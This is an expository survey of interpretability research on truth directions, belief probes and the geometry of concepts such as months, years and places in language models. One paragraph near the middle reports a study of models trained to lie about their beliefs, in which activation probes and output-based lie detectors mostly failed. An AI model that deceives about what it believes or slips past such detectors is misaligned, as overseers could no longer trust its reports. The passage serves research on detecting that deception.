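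Accuracy on labeled statements probably can't settle what a truth direction tracks. People can only label statements whose truth is clear and easy to check, so the true statements in any such dataset are nearly the same ones that are commonly believed, appear in textbooks or are easy to verify online. Better datasets can rule out some of these alternatives but not all. If a few labels repeat a popular error, a probe for common belief would score higher than a probe for truth.

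Their second argument is that a probe could turn information in the activations into accurate verdicts that play no part in what the model does. Suppose, by analogy, that someone forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing whatever he says. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's statements, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because he invests according to his own predictions.

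Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn these arguments into four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence.** It gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, and the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It also works for statements joined by "and" or "or".
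- **Uniformity.** The same formula reads it on every subject. A direction that flips between subjects does not qualify.
- **Use.** The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd, so a probe that rates both statements as true is incoherent. Uniformity matters most in practice because it would justify trusting a probe on questions that nobody can label.

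Use is the hardest to test, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's aims. An honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from true beliefs but write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model then recommended a newspaper for a walk in the rain, it would be using the direction as a belief. This is a stricter test than getting a model to label a statement FALSE, because a direction could change only the label.

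Some researchers look inside the model partly because they consider its behavior weak evidence of what it believes. For example, one cannot pay a model for winning a bet. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, are more optimistic about behavioral evidence. They inferred a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs and interpreted it as a degree of belief. For highly capable models, this quantity also predicted responses to new prompts. "Belief" could therefore describe a model's behavior well even if no single direction in its activations encodes it.

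### The most prominent feature wins

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues that needs no labels, relies on coherence alone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this is not enough to single out knowledge. Take any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, and let the probe give

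p(x⁺) = h, p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value, for any property h. The proof does not show that a linear probe can compute every such property, or that training would find such a probe. The property the probe learns depends on what stands out in the activations.

To see what does stand out, the team used movie reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They added a randomly chosen word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt. CCS, PCA and a clustering method then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA and clustering mostly sorted the prompts by the added word. Many of the CCS runs did too, some of them perfectly. The runs differed only in their random starting weights.

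A more realistic version added the opinion of a character, Alice, described in the prompt as an expert everyone agrees with. The methods predicted her opinion rather than the review's. In another experiment, example answers showed Alice classifying texts correctly unless they were about companies. She misclassified those on purpose because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies, even though she had not yet stated one. PCA and clustering still mostly gave the right answer in this experiment.

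Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, so the right answers were still in the activations. They were just less prominent than something else.

It is less certain that the probes found Alice's opinion itself. Farquhar and colleagues note that a feature tracking whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears in two places would explain the result equally well. In the "Banana" experiment, the methods must similarly have picked up some combination of the added word and the answer before it. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a direction for that word alone would cancel out when one text's activation is subtracted from the other's.

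The wording of the prompt also mattered. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy rose when the prompt asked for literal answers free of popular myths. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because a method for detecting knowledge should not depend on such instructions. Levinstein and Herrmann had suggested using such prompts to make a representation of truth easier to find. Without labels, though, researchers cannot tell which prompt brings out what the model knows.

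Stricter consistency rules may not help much in identifying a model's own knowledge. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and Farquhar and colleagues expect these representations to be about as consistent as that knowledge.

### When a conversation changes the verdict

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a direction fitted to labeled examples keeps its meaning as a conversation develops. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each answered once with "Yes" and once with "No", and read the activation at the answer word. For each question, they subtracted the wrong answer's score on the direction from the right answer's. They call the sum of these differences the margin, and it is negative if the wrong answers score higher overall.

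The direction that reversed on "opposite day" had a negative margin there. The model's accuracy on general facts also fell, from 99.0 to 11.8 percent, so the direction tracked the model's answers rather than the facts.

The team fitted its new direction on data that included opposite-day examples, then tested it in two role-play conversations. One is about the model's consciousness, and in the other the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

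| Questions | Earlier conversation | Model's accuracy (percent) | Verdict of the new direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | None | 99.0 | Right |
| General facts | Consciousness | 95.0 | Right |
| General facts | Chakras | 95.0 | Right |
| Consciousness | None | 86.4 | Right |
| Consciousness | Consciousness | 36.4 | Reversed |
| Chakras | None | 77.8 | Right |
| Chakras | Chakras | 0 | Reversed |

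The direction reversed only for questions on the conversation's topic, the same questions on which the model changed its answers. The direction could therefore be tracking either the model's answer or what is accepted in the conversation. Training on opposite day had accounted for one way in which answers can differ from facts, but not this one.

Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe the shift as role play rather than a change in the model's beliefs. When they gave the model a scripted argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the reading along the direction swung back and forth with each change of speaker. Science-fiction stories had much weaker effects, even one about a conscious model named Gemma. Replaying a conversation written by another model had about the same effect as a conversation with Gemma itself.

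Another result suggests that the direction does not just track the model's answers. At the end of the chakras conversation, the team added an exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticizes its earlier replies. The direction moved much of the way back for questions about chakras. The margin shrank for general facts, although the model still answered about 95 percent of them correctly. The team had not expected this and suggests that self-criticism may make the model less confident.

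The study covers only a few conversations. The chakras results are easier to interpret than those about consciousness, because whether a language model is conscious is unsettled. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. The team read the activations after the answer, so these experiments do not show that the direction influences what the model says.

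A separate experiment steered the model, just before it answered, along a direction that normally pushes it toward "Yes". The same push moved it toward "No" after the chakras conversation, but toward "Yes" as usual after the consciousness conversation.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief must be within a conversation, but they suggest that new information should not overturn all of a model's beliefs. The direction's readings on the general facts meet this standard, but its readings on the topic of the conversation seem to reflect the views of whichever character the model is playing.

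### Whether activations know more than outputs

Several studies report that a truth direction can reveal more than the model's answer does, which would be impossible if it only tracked that answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe was better than other methods at picking the correct answer from several that a model had generated, though their probes carried over only to tasks that required similar skills. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, could only partly confirm earlier findings of this kind, and had trouble getting probes to work on statements that models had generated themselves.

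The answer depends heavily on how one measures what the outputs know. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which a scoring method ranks the right one higher. They speak of hidden knowledge if a score based on activations does better than every score based on output probabilities. They used three output scores:

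- the probability of the answer's text after the question, P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × …, where a₁, a₂ and so on are the answer's tokens
- the same probability adjusted for length, P(a | q)^(1/n) for n tokens
- the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct

One of the 1,700 questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B gave the text "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. Among eight pairs of right and wrong answers, the text's probability was higher for the right answer in three, the adjusted probability in two, and the probability of "True" in five. A linear probe scored the right answer higher in all eight.

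The probe also did best on average, in all three models and for all four types of question (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors). Its relative gain over the best output score averaged 40 percent, which is equivalent to a score rising from 0.50 to 0.70. The gain was 57 percent for Gemma, 48 percent for Mistral-7B and 14 percent for Llama-3-8B. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5 percent.

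For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe was trained on right answers that were also the model's top answers, so a tendency to score unlikely text highly cannot explain this. But the practical benefit was modest. The answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 was right 23.7 percent of the time, compared with 22.3 percent for the most probable answer.

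In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction from wrong to right answers on multiple-choice questions. They picked the option that scored highest along it, and compared this mainly with choosing by the probability of each option's text. The direction did better, and they suggest that models contain more information about correctness than their outputs reflect. That conclusion depends on whether text probability is a fair measure of what the outputs can show.

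*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes two ways to put a multiple-choice question to a model. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and each answer is scored by the probability of its text. In the lettered format, the prompt also lists all the answers, marked A, B, C and D, and each is scored by the probability of its letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) explains that cloze scores depend on both how likely a text is to be the answer and how likely it is as a piece of language, so an oddly worded right answer scores too low.

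| | Gekhman and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | Up to 1,000 that the model generated, plus the right one if missing | The listed options |
| Output scores | Text probability, with and without adjustment for length, and probability of "True" | Mainly text probability (cloze) |
| Does the model see the rival answers? | No | No |
| Result for activations | Better than all three output scores | Generally better than text probability |

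The two studies agree that activations usually beat the probability of an answer's text, but this does not show that activations beat the best the model can do when asked in a suitable way. Gekhman and colleagues did not test lettered scoring, which counts as an output score under their own definition, so any knowledge it reveals is not hidden. 1,000 answers are too many to list under letters, but they could have shown the model two at a time. They call the gap between their probe and the output scores a lower bound because a better probe might widen it, but a better output score might narrow it.

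Lettered scoring has its own advantage because the model can compare the options and rule some out. Recognizing an answer in a list is also easier than producing it, so a good score in that format would not contradict the finding about answers that never appear in 1,000 attempts.

Armstrong and colleagues report the largest gains over text probability on TruthfulQA. One would expect text probability to do worse there, because popular errors are likely text. But the true answers in such a set often deny a popular belief, so they may share a style that a direction fitted to similar questions could detect. Testing a classifier given only the words would help to show whether the gains come from truth or style.

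Researchers can also measure how much activations add to a predictor based on outputs, instead of comparing the two separately. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined several output signals into one predictor of errors, then added hidden states. On multiple-choice questions, adding them raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, where the output signals alone already predicted errors almost perfectly, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004.

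Part of the information a probe adds may be how hard each question is. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they could still be used to separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues compare only answers to the same question, so difficulty cannot explain the gap they found.

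The clearest way to separate a model's judgment from its answer is to study models that say the opposite of what they believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 such models and confirmed their beliefs from the reasoning they wrote before answering. On ordinary models prompted to lie, two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities detected lies better the more capable the model was. All three did much worse on the 13 trained models, and Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose reasoning showed their beliefs.

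## Deriving the shapes from the statistics of text

Circles of months and maps of places appear in models of different sizes and designs, and rough maps appear even in static word vectors. The models and the word vectors are all trained on text, so the shapes may come from the text itself. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive several of the shapes from a single statistic, how often two words occur near each other.

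### From word counts to vectors

The team counted pairs of words in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting for more. If two words are unrelated, Pᵢⱼ is about Pᵢ × Pⱼ. The following score measures the departure from this:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

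It is 0 for unrelated words, 1 for words that occur together three times as often as chance predicts, and −2 for words that never occur together.

Karkada and others showed earlier that training a method like Word2Vec roughly amounts to choosing word vectors whose dot products match these scores, so that wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ Mᵢⱼ. The best choice comes from the eigenvectors of the matrix M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that changes only by a constant factor, the eigenvalue λ, when multiplied by M. Each eigenvector v, scaled to length 1, gives word i the coordinate √λ × vᵢ, so the coordinates with the largest eigenvalues vary most. If the vectors have enough dimensions to match M fully, the shape formed by the months depends only on the entries of M for pairs of months.

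### Why the months form a circle

In Wikipedia, January and February occur together about as often as November and December do. Karkada and colleagues therefore assume that the score for two months depends only on the time between them, counted the shorter way around the year. They call this translation symmetry.

Four seasons with made-up scores are enough to show the consequence:

| | Spring | Summer | Fall | Winter |
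|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fall | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. Multiplying it by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 0.9 × (1, 0, −1, 0), and multiplying it by (0, 1, 0, −1) gives 0.9 × (0, 1, 0, −1). These two eigenvectors have the same eigenvalue, so the coordinates they give the seasons have the same scale. Spring lies at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), fall at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), which puts the seasons in order around a circle.

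For twelve months, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines. Let C(d) be the score for two months d apart. Multiplying the matrix by a wave with k cycles per year, cos(2πkj/12) for month j, gives for month i

Σ C(d) cos(2πk(i + d)/12) = [Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12)] × cos(2πki/12)

where d runs from 0 to 11. (Expanding the left side also produces sine terms, but they cancel because C is the same for d months ahead and d months back.) The result is the original wave multiplied by the number in square brackets, which is its eigenvalue. The sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue, and together the two form a circle. The wave with k = 0 gives every month the same coordinate, and PCA removes it by subtracting the average.

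This leaves one circle for each k, and a plot of the top two components shows a clean ring only if one of them is much larger than the rest. Their sizes depend on how quickly the scores fall as months get farther apart. In Wikipedia, the decline is close to exponential. If the year runs from −1 to 1 and the scores fall by a factor of e over a distance σ, the variance along each coordinate of the nth wave is proportional to

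aₙ² = 2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)

At σ = 1, which is half a year, this gives:

| Cycles per year | aₙ² | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.049 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.022 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.013 | 4% |

The first wave has about 3.7 times the variance of the second, so the top two components show a circle. (The formula assumes many evenly spaced dates; for twelve months, the ratio is about 3.5.) If the scores fell much faster, with σ = 0.1, the ratio would be only 1.3, and a little noise could hide the circle.

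The third component corresponds to the wave with two cycles per year. It rises and falls twice around the ring, bending it into a saddle shaped like a Pringles chip. Modell and colleagues saw this bend in the third dimension of Mistral's rings.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked the months on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average score for each gap between months explained 87 percent of the variance in the pairs' scores, so the symmetry is approximate but strong. Neighboring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the first circle and 66 on the second, close to the 30 and 60 that the theory predicts.

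The theory also extends to other symmetries. In Bach's 371 chorales, how often two chords occur close together stays roughly the same if you shift both chords up by the same interval or swap major and minor in a particular way. From this, the theory predicts that the 12 major and 12 minor chords form interleaved circles, and the predicted vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the actual ones. Chords are a harder test than months because the theory was not built around them.

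### Years and places

Years do not wrap around, so their matrix is not circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved this case too, again assuming that the scores fall exponentially with the time between years. The eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but they do not complete a whole number of cycles over the range of years.

If the period runs from −1 to 1 and σ = 1, the first component is proportional to sin(2.03x), which rises over most of the period and falls slightly near each end. The second follows cos(3.29x), which is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotting the two against each other gives an arch. Later components oscillate faster and add ripples. An arch can look like an incomplete circle, which may explain why researchers found the years of the 20th century arranged in a ring in GPT-2.

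In word vectors trained on Wikipedia, the years from 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years break the symmetry. Activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, also follow the curve, but years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 are more similar than the theory predicts. The model reads years one digit at a time, so these years share their last two tokens.

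For places, distance on a map replaces time. The team built a matrix for the 48 contiguous US states, with scores that fall exponentially with the distance between the states' centers, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The top eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, like broad waves. Since each wave bends the map in another dimension, the states lie on a curved sheet. The team found similar patterns in word vectors, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma 2 2B. However, they compared the maps and chose the matrix's two parameters by eye. For Gemma, they left out the first component, which mostly separated two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

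### Why a linear formula can recover coordinates

If a year's vector consists of sines and cosines, it may seem odd that a linear probe can recover the year itself. The reason is that one can build a straight line out of waves. For x between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π) [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …]

Each sine is one of the vector's coordinates times a constant, so the probe only has to take a weighted sum of the coordinates. The first sine alone gives an R² of 0.61, the first two 0.76, and the first ten 0.94.

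These figures are for a period that wraps around, where the waves have to approximate a sudden jump from 1 back to −1. The approximation is easier on an open curve, which has no such jump. In the example with σ = 1, the first component alone is close enough to a straight line to predict the year with an R² of 0.95.

Maps need more components than timelines. Karkada and colleagues proved an upper bound on the squared error for evenly spaced points that wrap around. With r components, the bound falls as 1/r for a timeline and as 1/√r for a map, so halving it takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a dozen components were enough to put places roughly in order, but accurate coordinates took many more.

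The derivation also makes a good probe score less surprising, because such a score requires only that the names of nearby places appear together in text more often than those of distant places, and that training preserves this pattern.

### Removing every sentence with two months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on how often months occur together. They set the scores for all pairs of months to 0, as if the months were unrelated, and computed new word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in calendar order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the deleted scores.

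The months' co-occurrences with other words still contain this information. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". December and January both have high scores with winter words, so their vectors are similar to those of winter words and therefore to each other. The vectors could also reproduce the zeros between months if they had as many dimensions as there are words, but with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words they can keep only the strongest patterns in M, which include the seasons.

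The team's model of this effect gives each word i a time of year tᵢ at which it is most common. At time t, its frequency is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at 0 and averages to 0 over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u) × g(u + Δ) over the year. It depends only on the difference between tᵢ and tⱼ, so the symmetry that the team had assumed for months now follows from the seasons. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves also grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the 144 scores among twelve months changes the matrix by a fixed amount, which matters less and less as the number of seasonal words grows.

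In a smaller test, the team used only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the scores between months set to 0. The seasonal words restored the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not. The team had chosen the seasonal words because their association with the months rises and falls once a year, so their success was almost guaranteed. The test with the whole vocabulary is stronger evidence because it involved no such selection.

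### Compression and the circle

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the same circle in a network trained to compress text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each short stretch of Wikipedia and trained an autoencoder to compress this list into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. When it used 1,000 numbers, its vectors for the months formed a circle, as the months did when the team applied PCA directly to the data.

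Some of the interference between features is useful here, although the usual account of superposition treats it as harmful. The vectors for "Christmas" and "December" lie close together, so the presence of "December" raises the network's estimate that "Christmas" also occurs, which is often correct. If all twelve months occur, their contributions nearly cancel.

As the autoencoder's number of dimensions grew, the circle disappeared and the vectors for the months became perpendicular to one another, while the Roman numerals from I to X stayed in order for longer. This happens because the autoencoder has to rebuild each word exactly, which it can do by storing every word separately once it has enough dimensions. Word2Vec instead has to match co-occurrence scores, which requires the circle even when there are plenty of dimensions. Language models have far fewer dimensions than there are words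 and concepts, so circles in them are consistent with both accounts.

Prieto and colleagues also show that a map can form without co-occurrence statistics. They trained a small network on the relative positions of 1,000 US cities (for example, Seattle is northwest of Denver). Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities co-occurred more often than chance. The network still learned a map, because subtracting coordinates solves the task, and a probe located held-out cities from it with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent when the team kept only the directions that carried the coordinates, and to 22 percent, no better than guessing among four quadrants, when they removed those directions.

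A shape alone does not show how it arose. A map in a language model could reflect which place names occur together in text, or the model could have learned it because it needs positions to predict text.

### Where the theory stops

The proofs apply to word vectors, which depend only on how often pairs of words occur together. Language models also learn from word order and longer contexts, and the evidence that their activations have the same shapes comes from comparing plots and measurements.

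The word "may" is both a month and a verb, and a static vector has to cover both uses. This pulls May away from its place on the circle of months, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when computing the principal components. In Gemma 2 2B, May was also out of place in every layer when the prompt was only the month's name. When the name followed "The month of the year is", May moved toward its proper place over successive layers. The theory does not explain how the model uses the context to do this.

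Even for word vectors, some of the assumptions hold only roughly. The proofs assume that all of M's eigenvalues are positive or zero, but in the Wikipedia data about half are negative. The team gives a more general version that allows negative eigenvalues, and says the simpler one usually gets the overall size of a shape wrong but its proportions right. Perfect symmetry would also make every month equivalent, but Llama has trouble with sums that pass December, which Feucht and colleagues take as a sign that the cycle still has a start and an end.

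### Why true statements might share a direction

Truth may also affect the statistics of text, although it has no natural position on a line or circle. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to occur near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

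They looked for this pattern in 2,913 articles in which people had labeled how certain it was that each event happened. About 2.1 percent of the events were labeled "certainly false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both have the label 0.044 percent of the time. The actual figure was 0.09 percent, about twice as high. However, this label marks events that the text presents as not having happened, as in "the army did not attack". A true report can contain many such events, so the count is only weak support for the hypothesis.

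In the experiments, the team trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of four tokens: two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In 99 percent of the sequences, both attributes were correct. In the rest, both were random. After a wrong first attribute, the best prediction for the second gives every attribute equal probability, so the network predicts better if it tracks whether the first was true. The gain is small, at most about 0.08 bits per sequence, compared with 1 bit if half the sequences were false.

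Training had two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, the network memorized the facts. At that stage, it gave the correct second attribute a probability close to 1 even when the first had been wrong. A linear probe abruptly began to separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the network began to make less confident predictions after a false statement. Making false sequences rarer delayed the second phase, which never occurred when there were none.

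A simplified version of the network shows how a direction for truth can arise from memorized facts. When the network reads "France", it adds a vector for the expected answer, "Paris", and subtracts one for "France". When it then reads "Paris", it subtracts a vector for "Paris" and adds one for its country, "France". These vectors largely cancel in a true statement like "France, Paris" but not in a false one like "France, Rome", so the false statement's activation is longer.

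The next step, layer normalization, turns the difference in length into a difference along a single direction by scaling every activation to the same length. This step is needed because the leftover vectors point different ways for different facts. Suppose every activation contains a shared part of length 1, and a false statement adds a leftover of length 2 at right angles to it. The total length is then √5, and scaling it down to 1 shrinks the shared part to about 0.45. In a true statement with no leftover, the shared part stays at 1, so projecting onto the shared part separates true statements from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that in their simplified network, no linear formula can separate the two without this scaling.

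They got the same two phases with small transformers of up to nine layers, trained on sentences about real facts, such as where people were born. However, they trained each network on a single kind of fact, so the experiments do not show whether one direction would work for several kinds, which is the question in dispute for truth directions in large models.

Llama-3-8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts in one respect. The team gave it two sentences about which languages people speak, then asked it which language another person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false sentences at layer 11 usually made the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. This is consistent with the model using a truth direction, but it does not show that the direction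 arose as it did in the small network.

In these experiments, "true" means the attribute that most often follows a subject in the training data, so a false claim repeated in nearly all texts would count as true. On this account, a truth direction starts out measuring agreement with what the model has memorized.

### Shapes that form within a prompt

A model can also form a new shape while reading a prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words from a random walk on the grid, so each word was a neighbor of the one before. The prompt did not mention a grid. As the list grew, the words' average activations at layer 26 came to form the grid in the first two principal components. When the words were arranged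 in a ring instead, their activations came to form a ring. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by layer 26.

The old shape sometimes remains alongside the new one. When the team arranged the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the calendar ring stayed in the first two components and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough examples, the model still predicted the next day in the scrambled order well.

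The team measured how well the activations fit a grid or ring with the energy

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbors and 0 for other pairs. Low energy means that neighbors have similar activations. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions improved rapidly, so the team suggests that the model searches for an arrangement with low energy. On a ring, the patterns with the lowest energy, apart from giving every word the same value, are a sine and a cosine with one cycle. These are the same waves as for the months, because the matrix A is also circulant. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the model in effect computes co-occurrence statistics within the prompt.

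Researchers disagree about whether the model works out the whole grid. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) describes a reply by Arditi, who found attention heads in the same Llama model that look up earlier occurrences of the current word and copy what came next. Arditi argues that these heads explain the improvement without using the grid's overall structure. Park and colleagues had tested a simple form of copying, in which the model gets a word right after seeing it once or twice, but it did not match the model's accuracy. Heads that gather evidence more gradually could fit better.

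*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduced the shapes but found that models often could not use them flexibly. This limitation is easier to explain if the shapes are a by-product of tracking which words are neighbors than if the model has a map it can use.

### Shapes come before skills

Shapes can also be present during training long before the model can make much use of them. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) studied publicly released copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at many points in training. For each copy, they measured how well a linear formula could recover positions on a target shape from prompts such as "The month of March". They also tested whether the model could take steps, as in "three months after March". The table shows how many tokens the model had been trained on when each measure reached half its final level.

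| Concept | Shape | Taking steps |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and number words | 4 to 21 billion | 84 to 210 billion |
| Months, hours and ordinals | 4 to 21 billion | 630 billion to 3.9 trillion |

The shapes appear early, as expected if they come from simple statistics, which a model can learn before it learns to calculate. Hong and colleagues found that positions on a wrong shape were often almost as easy to recover as positions on the right one, so the measure cannot identify the exact shape. The first column therefore shows when the information became readable, not when a circle or helix formed.

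Despite this delay, the shape can help a model learn the skill. Hong and colleagues trained small models from scratch on web text with some addition problems, and for part of the training rewarded them for arranging numbers in a helix. In models with 53 million parameters, this raised accuracy on new problems, averaged over all of training, from 18 to 70 percent. A helix with the numbers in scrambled order gave no gain. But the helix helped only while a model was learning. When the team moved the activations of saved copies of OLMo-2 onto a perfect helix without further training, accuracy never rose by more than 2 points, and copies that were already better at addition lost more.
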